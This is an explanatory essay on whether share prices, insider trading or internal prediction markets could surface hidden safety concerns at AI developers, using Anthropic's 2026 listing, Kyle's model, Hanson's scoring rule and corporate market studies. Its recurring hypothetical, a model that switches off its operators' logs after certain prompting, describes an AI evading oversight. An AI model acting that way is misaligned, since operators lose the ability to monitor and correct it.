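# Whether Financial and Prediction Markets Can Reveal Hidden Safety Concerns Inside AI Developers

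## What a market would have to reveal, and the markets that exist

Price discovery is the process by which trading brings information into a price. Someone who knows a company is in worse shape than others think can make money by selling its shares. The selling pushes the price down, so people watching the price learn something even though the seller never spoke to them.

The same mechanism might give early warning of dangerous artificial intelligence. Engineers at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may know of a danger in a system well before managers, regulators or the public do. If some of them traded on that knowledge, a price might move before an accident. Some proponents would let insiders trade on what they know. Others would have developers run prediction markets among their own staff, in which employees buy and sell contracts that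 pay out if a stated event happens. Sceptics of both schemes would prefer that worried employees report the danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it.

### Which knowledge counts

A safety concern is hidden when people inside a developer worry that a particular system could fail in a particular way and have not told outsiders who would act differently if they knew. Suppose a testing team finds that a model due for release in three weeks will, after a certain kind of prompting, switch off the logs its operators rely on. The team tells a manager, the manager keeps the release date, and no customer or regulator hears about it.

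A risk that a company has already disclosed in general terms does not count as a hidden safety concern. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, included a section of risk factors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering. A company can use such a section to warn that its products might cause harm without disclosing that a particular model failed a particular test. Public criticism does not count as hidden either. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before its shares began trading. That criticism was therefore already available to traders when they set the opening price.

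A disagreement about forecasts does not count as a hidden concern either. The research firm New Constructs argued in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share. With the 13.4 billion shares counted in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), that target values the company at about $2 trillion, fourteen times New Constructs' figure. There is no sign that either firm has secret information. People inside a developer can differ just as widely about how soon AI will become dangerous. A market may be a good way to average their opinions, but the average would not reveal anything that someone was concealing.

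The last thing to set aside is a danger that nobody has noticed, because markets can reveal only what somebody knows. The prospect of profit might lead someone to look for such a danger, and some short sellers do investigate companies for that reason, but nobody can trade on a danger before finding it.

### How bad news pays

If a share trades at $80 and bad news will bring it down to $60 once everyone hears it, an employee who owns shares can sell now and avoid a $20 loss on each. Only people who already own shares can do this.

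Short selling lets people who don't own a stock bet against it. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for $80, later buys one back at $60 and returns it to the lender, keeping the $20 difference minus the borrowing fee. If the price rises to $120 first, the short seller is down $40 and the broker demands more collateral, so someone who was right about the company may still have to close the position at a loss before the news comes out.

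A put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, caps that loss. Someone might pay $3 for the right to sell at $75 within three months. If the share drops to $60, the right is worth $15, a profit of $12, or four times the stake. If the share doesn't fall below $75 in that time, the buyer loses the $3, so the buyer has to be right about the timing as well as the danger. US exchanges introduced options on Anthropic's shares on 23 November 2026 (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). The next day traders exchanged almost 500,000 contracts by noon, some of them betting on a fall and some on a rebound (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*).

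An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. Traders read a price of 20 cents as roughly a 20% chance. An employee who privately puts the chance at 70% can buy at 20 cents and expect to gain 0.70 × $1 − $0.20 = 50 cents on each contract, and the buying pushes the price up towards 70 cents. The contract's price refers to one event, whereas a share price reflects everything that affects a company's profits. But somebody has to think of the event in advance and write a rule for deciding whether it happened.

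In each case the price moves because whoever is on the other side of the trade adjusts their offers. A market maker, a dealer or computer formula that always offers to buy and sell, lowers its quotes as sell orders accumulate. Dealers do this partly to avoid buying from people who know more than they do.

Economists traditionally distinguish three forms of market efficiency by how much information prices reflect. In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices, so nobody can profit from studying price charts. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, so they adjust quickly once news is out. In the strong form, they reflect all information, including what only insiders know.

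Early warning needs the strong form of market efficiency, at least for the danger in question. A semi-strong market would respond within minutes to a report of an accident, which is too late. The difference shows in a contract that would pay if Anthropic announced a share offering before 1 September 2026. On 1 June Anthropic disclosed that it had filed confidentially for one, and the price rose from 5% to 36% that day, according to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?*, which reads like an automated summary and deserves some caution. Anthropic's executives, lawyers and bankers must have known for weeks that the filing was coming, but the 5% price did not reflect their knowledge.

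Probably no market can be perfectly strong-form efficient. If prices already reflected every secret, nobody could profit by trading on one, so nobody would have a reason to. A market could still warn outsiders if enough inside knowledge reached the price soon enough for them to notice.

### Five conditions for an early warning

1. Someone who knows of the danger is able and willing to trade. The law, an employer's rules or a contract may stand in the way, and so may loyalty, or the fear of getting caught.

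2. The failure changes what the asset pays. An event contract meets this condition if its author picked the right event. A share meets it only so far as the failure would cost shareholders money, through lost customers, say, or a lawsuit. Harm that falls entirely on strangers may leave the shares untouched.

3. The price moves by more than its usual noise. If traders raise their estimate of the chance of a failure by Δp, and the failure would destroy a fraction L of the share's value, the price should fall by about Δp × L. Ten extra percentage points on a failure that would cost a fifth of the company gives 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Anthropic's shares lost 8.5% on 20 November amid a broad retreat from AI stocks, as Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, reported. Four days later they were down 13% at one point, and Inquisitr could give no clear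 cause. They had won back roughly half of that by the close, going by the prices in Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Nobody would pick out a 2% fall in a week like that. A newly listed share is jumpier than most, so the comparison is a harsh one, but an event contract on the same failure would have risen by ten cents on the dollar.

4. The price is hard to fake. A manager who wants calm can buy, and a rival who wants a scare can sell. The cost of doing so depends on liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. In a thin market, one with little liquidity, a modest sum may be enough.

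5. Somebody reads the price and acts in time. A falling share price does not come with a reason attached, and whoever sees it needs the power to do something. At many companies unhappy shareholders can vote the directors out. At Anthropic, by the terms of its registration statement, a company that the founders organised controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A majority of the board answers to a different body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees could respond to a warning, though they would have to be watching a share price in which they have no money.

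### What traders can buy and sell in December 2026

Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, has traded publicly for years, and so has Meta. Both make most of their money from advertising, and the safety of one model has little effect on their share prices. Alphabet also has stakes in other AI developers. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Dina. In July it also reported holding $94.1 billion of stock in SpaceX, according to a briefing that ran alongside The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Someone who shorts Alphabet because of a problem at Google DeepMind is therefore also betting against two of DeepMind's competitors.

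SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). It sold its shares at $135, and they closed their first day 19% higher, as Constantin reported. By 23 July they had fallen to $118.24. SpaceX's share price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses, which dilute any signal about its AI work, as advertising does at Alphabet and Meta.

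Anthropic's shares come closest to a pure bet on one developer. Priced at $83, they began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) had announced the evening before. The company and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, according to its closing statement (Anthropic, 2026), or about 8.4% of the company by MarketWatch's calculation. The first trade was at $111.50, but by 24 November the shares had fallen below $83. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery". Traders that week seem to have been working out how much to pay for Anthropic's growth, without considering safety.

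OpenAI remains private. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, was warning of safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A trader with a view on OpenAI can trade shares in Microsoft or SoftBank, which both hold large stakes, but news about OpenAI affects those shares less than it affects the value of OpenAI itself. If OpenAI made up a tenth of such a company's value, news that took 10% off OpenAI would lower the company's shares by 1%.

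The alternative is to trade OpenAI's own shares through private sales. MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among the ten most actively traded private companies in August, although Fortune (2026) had relayed reports in June that demand for its shares was weak. Private sales are a poor way to reveal bad news, however. They have no continuous public price and no ordinary way to sell short, so in practice only existing holders can act on a worry. Companies also try to control who buys. Before its listing, Anthropic refused to let special-purpose vehicles, funds that exist to hold one company's shares, own its stock. Many claimed to have access anyway, and Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) judged some of the arrangements nearly impossible to police. Outsiders have difficulty even finding the prices set in such deals.

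That leaves Anthropic as the developer where an insider's knowledge could most directly reach a public price. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity on the day of the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early staff presumably own far more than recent hires.

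Anthropic's employees and founders can't yet sell most of their shares. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), the prospectus let employees and consultants sell 10% of their locked-up shares from the first trade, and they can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The founders must wait until about 180 days after the debut to sell 29% of theirs. MarketWatch puts the first-day allowance at up to 315 million shares, including those held by former staff and by officers and directors who are not founders. Traders exchanged 857 million shares that day. The public can't tell how many of those came from staff, because only the eight officers and directors must report their trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.

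Large outside holders have their own release dates. MarketWatch lists 303 million shares for release on each of 15 December and 5 January, and 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. Releasing that many shares tends to lower the price regardless of what anyone knows about safety, so a fall around one of those dates would be weak evidence of a safety problem.

Staff sales may carry even less information than these terms suggest. In July Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering making all its employees sell through preset trading plans, to avoid insider-trading concerns. At most companies, only top executives and some legal and finance staff use such plans. The plans fix the schedule of sales in advance, so a sale doesn't reflect anything the employee learned after scheduling it.

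## The view that insiders' trades expose what companies hide

Bans on insider trading protect the people on the other side of the trade. Henry Manne, an American law professor, thought the bans did more harm than good, and in a 1966 book he proposed legalising insider trading. *Insider Trading in a Mannean Marketplace* (Bullard, 2016) summarises his argument that letting insiders profit from undisclosed information would bring it into share prices faster, and that capital would then move faster to its best uses.

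A later essay, *Insider Trading* (Manne, 2005), comes closer to the subject of danger, which that reasoning doesn't address. It draws on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices combine knowledge no central planner could collect. The head of a large company has the same problem as the planner, because the people who know what is going wrong may work many levels below. If those people trade on what they know, some of it reaches the share price, where top managers and large shareholders can see it. A chief executive who never heard about a failed safety test might still notice the share price falling and start asking questions.

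Manne wanted almost everyone with new information to trade on it. An op-ed of his, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Henry Manne on Behavioral Finance & Insider Trading* (2006), lists assembly-line workers, office boys, accountants and competitors among the people who "should all be encouraged to buy or sell stocks." He made an exception for anyone whom a contract or other legal duty forbids to trade, which matters a good deal for AI developers.

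### From an engineer's worry to a public price

Knowledge of a danger is scattered among people who came across it at work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) points out that employees learn of fraud as a by-product of doing their jobs, and the same must be true of an engineer who sees a model switch off its logs. Asking everyone to fill in a form would not collect such knowledge. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) argues that people inside companies guard what they know because it gives them an advantage, and that they can lie when asked. Managers often say it is easier to find out what a competitor is doing than what another division of their own company is.

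Speaking up can also hurt an employee's career and finances. An engineer who goes to a regulator may lose the job and struggle to find another. Dyck and colleagues found that people who expose fraud generally gain little reputation from it, except for journalists who expose large cases. Staff who own shares also lose money if their warning lowers the share price. Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million in shares when the company listed, so a warning that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the average holder about $880,000.

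The engineer can sell shares or buy a contract without telling anyone anything. The other party to the trade doesn't learn who the engineer is, although brokers keep records that investigators can ask for. The trade also makes the engineer money. Ribstein (2011), in *The whistleblower rules and insider trading*, preferred such trading to the bounties that US regulators were then introducing for whistleblowers. An official who awards a bounty has to judge how important and original the information is. If the whistleblower trades instead, the size of the price movement reflects both and determines the reward.

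The trades then have to move the price. Hanson observes that prices already reflect most of the information in official company disclosures by the time companies publish them. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes a contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize that rose from under 2% to over 70% in the hours before the announcement. The Norwegian Nobel Institute opened an inquiry into a possible leak. Macey and Enriques consider the rise an example of the market working as it should. A few hours' warning might help a journalist, but it would probably be too little for anyone trying to stop the release of a dangerous model.

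Once the price has moved, anyone can look it up, and nobody has to persuade an editor or official first. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) says that everyone benefits from the better forecast, whether or not they traded.

Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, had already taken the argument to its conclusion in *Getting the Word Out about Fraud* (2007). He defines "whistleblower information" as what a whistleblower might disclose to the authorities, and argues that trading on it serves essentially the same purpose as disclosing it. He thinks trading is often more effective, because it still works when officials are slow and is more credible, presumably because traders lose money if they are wrong. Blackmail is different because the blackmailer takes money to keep the same information secret. Macey regards trading as a complement to whistleblowing, not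 a replacement for it.

Macey was writing about fraud and corruption, which a company has no right to hide. But a developer that hides a safety concern may not have broken any law, for example if it keeps its release date after a bad test. Someone who accepts Macey's argument about fraud could therefore reject it for safety concerns, on the grounds that companies are entitled to keep ordinary research private.

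### What the informed trader earns

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published what became the standard model of insider trading. In its simplest version, there is one stock and one round of trading. The public's estimate of the value of a share has a mean of p₀ dollars and a standard deviation of s dollars. One insider knows the true value, v, and orders x shares, where a negative x means a sale. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to v, order a total of n shares, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of u. A market maker sees only the combined order, x + n, and sets the price at the best estimate of v given that total.

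A large total sell order might come from an insider with bad news, or from noise traders who happen to need cash. The market maker therefore moves the price only part of the way, by λ dollars for each share of net orders:

p = p₀ + λ(x + n)

The insider expects to make x(v − p₀ − λx), which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). Write β for 1/(2λ), the number of shares the insider trades per dollar of mispricing. A market maker who expects this behaviour makes the best estimate of v by setting λ = βs²/(β²s² + u²). Only one value of λ satisfies both equations:

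λ = s/(2u)

The insider's expected profit, averaged over all possible secrets, is su/2. The trade removes half of the original variance in the public's estimate.

If s = $10 and u = 100,000 shares, each 20,000 shares of net selling lowers the price by $1. An insider who knows the share is worth $20 less than its price sells 200,000 shares. On average, this lowers the price by $10 and earns the insider $10 a share, or $2 million. Most secrets change the share's value by less than $20, and the average profit across all secrets is $500,000.

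If the noise is cut to u = 100 shares, the same insider sells only 200 shares, but the market maker reacts a thousand times more strongly to each one because there is less noise to allow for. The price still falls by $10 on average, and the public's uncertainty still shrinks from $10 to about $7. The two prices are equally informative, but the insider's average profit in the thin market is $500.

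The insider in Kyle's model always trades because trading doesn't put their career at risk. A real engineer would probably stay out of a thin market, since nobody would risk a career for $500, and the price would then reflect nothing the engineer knew. Hanson is right that prediction markets need only enough volume to tempt a few informed people, but a small market offers them little profit. He adds that people also trade to express a view or win bragging rights, though bragging rights are of little use to an insider who has to stay anonymous.

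### Paying for prices about AI labs

In Kyle's model, the insider's profit comes from noise traders, who lose on average exactly what the insider gains. If too few people are willing to lose money on a question, someone who wants the answer can supply the money instead.

A contributor to an online forum has proposed prediction markets on events inside AI labs. The markets would combine public information and draw out what insiders know, keeping the public and policymakers aware of what the labs are doing. The contributor cites 2024 as a precedent, saying that movements in prediction markets influenced the decision to replace Joe Biden as a presidential candidate.

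Kyle's formula gives a rough estimate of the cost. It is rough because Kyle assumed values on a bell curve, which a yes-or-no contract doesn't have. A contract that trades at 20 cents and pays a dollar or nothing has a standard deviation of 40 cents. For an insider to expect $500,000 from it, the noise trading would need a standard deviation of 2.5 million contracts, and whoever placed those trades would lose about $500,000 on average. That is a lot to spend on one question, though not for a foundation or a government that believed the danger was serious.

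The author concedes several problems. Some information about AI is dangerous in itself and should not leak. People may also behave worse if they expect leaks. For example, a manager who knows that test results will affect market prices might let fewer people see them, or order fewer tests. Traders may underprice the worst risks, because money paid out after human extinction is worth nothing. The author also worries about liquidity, and about lab employees growing even richer, since they have both inside knowledge and better AI tools to trade with.

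Existing prediction markets give limited support to the hope that such markets will draw out insiders. Macey and Enriques report a study by Gómez-Cram and three co-authors of every transaction on the exchange Polymarket, which attributes the accuracy of prices there to about 3% of accounts. Those traders are active in an average of 78 markets each and make their money by analysing public information faster or better than others. The study flagged 967 of roughly 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, who accounted for 0.2% of trading volume and appeared in 6% of markets. Careful insiders may have escaped the count, and the fear of prosecution keeps others away. Still, the skill in analysing public information that makes these markets accurate on elections and sport would not help traders predict a test result that only a developer's staff have seen.

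### The lithium in the hydrogen bomb

The best-known case of share prices revealing a secret dates from the early 1950s. Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. His engineering colleagues would not tell him which metal fueled the new hydrogen bomb, so he told them he would find out. He looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook and asked a broker for their share prices. Only the shares of the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply, and he correctly inferred that the fuel was lithium. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it.

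RAND destroyed the memorandum, and Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the study from old newspapers. Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. The newspapers show a slower rise:

| Date | Lithium Corp. share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | Low for the year |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 | |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.875 | Last trading day before the Castle Bravo test |
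| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 | Nine days after the press reported a hydrogen blast |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | |

The secret had partly leaked before the test. On 28 January 1954, the Wall Street Journal described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corp. as one of lithium's three producers. Anyone who bought the company's shares after that date could have been acting on the article.

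The rise in the autumn of 1953 is therefore more interesting. In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested it with an event study, which compares a share's movements around an event with its normal movements. The shares gained more than 20% between August and December, and from mid-November the gain was larger than chance would easily explain. But the result is fragile, because the gain no longer passes the usual 5% test of significance if the period that defines "normal" ends in June instead of July. On 30 November the company also reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year before. People who expected those earnings could have bought the shares without knowing anything about bombs, although the bomb programme may have been one reason earnings were rising.

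Alchian got the right answer from prices, which is impressive even if he misremembered the story as better than it was. He had some advantages that someone watching an AI developer would lack. He was choosing from a short list of metals, and he knew one of them had to be right. The secret was also good news for shareholders, and Lithium Corp. was small and made little besides lithium, so a government order could transform its business. Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were too large and varied for the bomb to affect their shares much.

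Lithium Corp.'s share price didn't reveal the hidden danger of the Castle Bravo test in advance, because nobody knew about it. The bomb's designers had missed a reaction in one form of lithium, so the explosion was two and a half times as large as they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat. When the Wall Street Journal reported on 12 March that the test had exposed 264 people to radiation, Lithium Corp. shares slipped 25 cents, then climbed to a new high because the accident had proved how powerful lithium was.

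### A fall without a reason

A falling share price doesn't show why people sold, so an insider's sale over a failed safety test looks the same as one to pay for a divorce. Insider trading can even make the price less accurate overall, because analysts who expect insiders to take the profits have less reason to spend months studying a company. Losing that research matters less when no analyst could have found the secret, but analysts might also notice dangers that the staff had missed.

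Unlike a share price, an event contract is tied to a specific danger. Hanson suggested letting insiders trade freely in contracts about their company, so long as their combined trades would leave its share price unchanged. He wanted to reveal more information without ordinary shareholders losing money to insiders. The idea would suit dangers that harm people outside the company without affecting its share price. But it is hardest to write a contract for a danger that only insiders have thought of, and an engineer who asked an exchange to list one would reveal the secret.

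### The profit in delay

An insider needs the information to stay secret until they finish trading. Kyle also studied an insider who can trade many times before the news comes out. This insider sells a little at a time to stay hidden among the noise traders. If trading is continuous and the total amount of noise is the same, the expected profit doubles to su, or $1 million in the first example above. The price moves gradually, reflecting everything the insider knows only by the end of trading, so the insider would lose money if anyone published the news halfway through.

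The risk that insiders will delay bad news to trade on it may be small for engineers. They rarely decide what a company discloses, and once they have sold, they have a reason to want the news out quickly. However, reporting it would lead people to ask who had been selling. Managers are more of a worry because they can hold back an announcement while they build up a position. Macey and Enriques treat this as a real cost of insider trading in shares. They think it matters much less in prediction markets, except for contracts on specific corporate events, which may deserve the same scrutiny as shares. A contract on whether a developer's model will fail seems to fit that exception. If the release is three weeks away, even a few days' delay in disclosure could matter. Hanson mentions a worse possibility, that traders might sabotage a company to profit from its fall.

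### Who decides whether staff may trade

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction-market platforms, have barred people from trading contracts tied to their employers. Hanson told Fortune (2026) that such restrictions are a mistake: "You want them trading." He was more cautious about shares in his 2007 paper, where he suggested letting each company set its own rules, or else requiring well-informed traders to announce their trades in advance, perhaps by an hour. Advance notice would protect ordinary investors, but it would tend to expose an engineer who traded instead of speaking out in order to stay anonymous.

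Letting the company decide whether its staff may trade is a bigger problem. Under Manne's exception, a developer could stop its staff from trading by writing a ban into their contracts. Macey and Enriques would likewise let people trade on information they hold lawfully, but would keep the rules against breach of confidence. Only Macey's 2007 argument for encouraging trades on whistleblower information seems not to require the company's consent, and it was about fraud and corruption.

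Hanson defends letting companies decide whether their insiders may trade, saying it is hard to find an externality, a harm to third parties, that would justify leaving the decision to regulators. That may be true for most corporate secrets, but a dangerous AI system might harm people outside the company, and they would want the warning whether or not it suited the developer's shareholders. Given the choice, a developer with something to hide would presumably forbid the trades.

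## The view that developers should run markets among their own staff

A developer that bans its staff from trading its shares can still let them bet against one another in an internal market. The company writes the contracts and usually supplies the money. A junior engineer can contradict a manager by buying a contract, without confronting anyone, and the information stays inside the company.

In *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance*, Abramowicz and Henderson (2007) argue for such markets because hierarchies are bad at passing information upward. Each manager chooses what to tell the next, so honest mistakes accumulate, and managers can leave out whatever would embarrass them. Someone lower down can go around them, but may lose a job for it. Abramowicz and Henderson doubt that legal protection for whistleblowers helps much when nobody has broken the law. An employee who thinks a supervisor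 has made an honest mistake will probably keep quiet. Many safety concerns at an AI developer would be about honest mistakes that break no law.

Suppose a manager tells the chief executive that testing went well, although engineers saw the model switch off its logs. If the engineers buy contracts that pay out after an incident, the price will rise, giving the chief executive evidence against the manager's report. Staff can buy more contracts the surer they feel, or stay out of the market if they know nothing about the model.

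When Boeing delayed the first deliveries of its 787 airliner by six months, its chief executive admitted that the state of the first plane had surprised the company. Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Markets or Insider Trading Could Reveal Information Hidden from Upper Management* relays the suggestion that a market might have warned him. It might have, but some of the people who knew presumably worked for Boeing's suppliers, and a market for Boeing's own staff would have excluded them.

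An internal market is less useful if senior leaders already know about the danger and have accepted it. More of the staff would find out, but regulators and the public would not. Abramowicz and Henderson suggest that boards could monitor some markets and that companies could publish the prices periodically. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask to see the prices.

### A formula that always trades

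On an ordinary exchange, an engineer who wants to buy a contract has to find a colleague who will sell it. In a small company market there may be no seller, and a colleague who suspects that the engineer knows something would be wise to refuse. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the extreme case, a theorem that rational traders who care only about profit never trade with each other. In Kyle's model, noise traders solve this problem by losing money to the insider, while the economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which the company loses the money instead.

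It is easiest to start with a single forecaster. The company asks an engineer for the probability, r, of some event, and promises to pay a + b ln r dollars if the event happens and a + b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The constant b sets how much is at stake. An engineer who believes the true probability is p expects to receive

a + b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

which is greatest when r = p. Honesty therefore pays best.

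Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, extends this to a group. Anyone can replace the current forecast if they pay the previous forecaster what the formula promised and accept the formula's payment for their own forecast. The payments in between cancel out, so the company pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last, no matter how many people trade.

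Traders don't need to see any of this, because software can present it as a market in one-dollar contracts. One contract pays if the event happens and another pays if it doesn't. If traders hold q₁ of the first and q₂ of the second, a cost function keeps track of the money:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Anyone who buys contracts pays the resulting increase in C. The price of the first contract is the rate at which C rises as q₁ rises:

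p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Take a contract that pays $1 if "this model will cause a reportable incident within six months of release". The company sets b at $100 and opens the market at 5%. An engineer who thinks the true chance is 20% buys until the price gets there:

Contracts bought = 100 × [ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.05/0.95)] ≈ 156

Cost = 100 × ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ $17

If the engineer is right about the 20%, the contracts are worth 0.20 × $156, or about $31, so the expected gain is about $14. The engineer has an 80% chance of losing the $17 and a 20% chance of making about $139.

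Few people would risk annoying their manager for an expected gain of $14. If the company raises b a thousandfold, to $100,000, the engineer buys about 156,000 contracts for $17,000 and expects to gain $14,000. The company can lose about $300,000, which is b × ln(1/0.05), if traders push the price almost to 100% and the incident happens. But Hanson shows that if the company opens the market at its own honest estimate, p, it can expect to lose no more than −b[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], or about $20,000 at 5%. A frontier developer could run a hundred such contracts at an expected loss of no more than about $2 million.

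The company would need to choose the opening price carefully. If it opened this market at 50% by default, the first person to push the price down to 5% would expect to make about $49,000 without any special knowledge.

The choice of b is harder, and Chen and Pennock call it "more art than science". If b is small, a few trades can swing the price widely, but if it is large, a trader with little money can hardly move the price. At b = $100,000, an engineer spending $1,000 would raise the price from 5% to less than 6%. The company can address this by giving everyone a large stake to trade with. Hanson notes that companies running such markets with real money already pay everyone's stakes, which also avoids problems with gambling laws.

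The formula rewards honesty only from someone who trades once. A person who expects to trade again might first push the price the wrong way, wait for colleagues to follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

### Better than the experts, by a little

Most companies that ran internal markets used them to forecast sales and deadlines. At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen of the company's laboratories and the economist Charles Plott gave employees real money to trade contracts on monthly product sales, while the official forecasters kept making their own forecasts. Chen told BusinessWeek (2006) that the markets, which ran from 1996 to 1999, beat the official forecast in six cases out of eight. A result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in seven. Abramowicz and Henderson report different counts for the same work: fifteen out of sixteen in one experiment and six out of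 ten in another. They add that Hewlett-Packard's forecasters may have been unusually bad.

Gerhard Ortner ran markets on project deadlines at Siemens. According to Abramowicz and Henderson, a market there predicted a project's completion date more reliably than the official forecasts did.

Microsoft also tried prediction markets. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) recounts that in August 2004 a manager in the company's testing organisation, who had heard the researcher Todd Proebsting talk about prediction markets, approached him about a piece of internal software due in November. By 2006 Microsoft had run 15 to 20 markets on when features would work and similar questions. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists bug counts among the subjects and says that the first system used Hanson's formula. In the slides *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), Hanson called the schedule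 markets a big win and found it striking that so few people at Microsoft were interested.

The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which analyses trades at Google, Ford and a company it calls Firm X. A 2013 draft of the paper identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials.

| | Google | Ford | Koch ("Firm X") |
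|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 chosen employees |
| Number who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Average trades each | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly sales, appeal of new features | Economy, commodity prices, politics |
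| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

Squared error counts large misses much more heavily than small ones. The Ford figure, which covers sales of six models over 13 weeks, is the hardest test of the three because Ford employs professionals to make these forecasts and plans its production around them. It is also the least certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the market were no better than the professionals. The Google and Koch figures are statistically stronger, but the experts there had an easier job and perhaps tried less hard. They only had to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, or name a midpoint, so that the company could write the contracts.

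Employees who bet seem to forecast somewhat better than the people whose job is forecasting, but they had one persistent fault, which matters more for safety than for sales.

### The people closest to a project bet on it

At Google, contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by an average of about 10 cents on the dollar, and contracts on finishing projects on time by about 24 cents. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz's regression, a project that traders gave an even chance of finishing on time had only about one chance in four. Contracts on product quality, which is more closely related to safety, seem to have been overpriced by about 8 cents, but there were only 22 of those markets, too few to rule out chance.

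At Google, the excess optimism in prices came from people who worked on a project and their friends, who made about a tenth of the trades. They tended to bet that the project would succeed, and they didn't profit from those bets. Experienced engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and more profitable, and their trades made prices more accurate. Cowgill and Zitzewitz can't tell whether the project teams were overconfident or trying to impress their managers, and suspect both.

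The same thing seems to have happened in what Hanson believes was the first corporate prediction market, at the software company Xanadu in 1990. A participant recalled in a comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that project insiders acted very confident of success while people on the periphery had doubts.

This casts doubt on the idea that a market would reveal what a safety team knows. Google's prices improved because many people who weren't on a project still knew enough to bet against it. A developer that lets only a dozen people see the results of a dangerous-capability test won't have those outsiders. Google itself kept some projects out of its markets because it couldn't share information about them widely. A safety team may be more pessimistic than a product team, since its job is to find faults. But its members may also own many shares in the company and may have spent a year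 making the model safe, both of which could make them more optimistic.

Share prices can also affect employees' mood. When Google's shares rose 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes in its staff market rose by 3 to 4 cents, and the effect faded within days. On the day Anthropic's shares lost 8.5%, a staff market there might have shown a sudden rise in worry about its models that was unrelated to the models themselves.

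*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) also found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. Ten worried traders at neighbouring desks may therefore all be relying on the same piece of evidence.

The optimism at Google had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Traders learned from experience, and those who lost money tended to give up. Koch's prices were accurate almost from the start. Its traders got plenty of practice, since they placed 220 trades each and most of its markets settled within about a month. Ford's markets on new features were the worst of all. They badly overrated features that employees were lukewarm about, and Ford changed the format after two weeks, before anyone could learn much.

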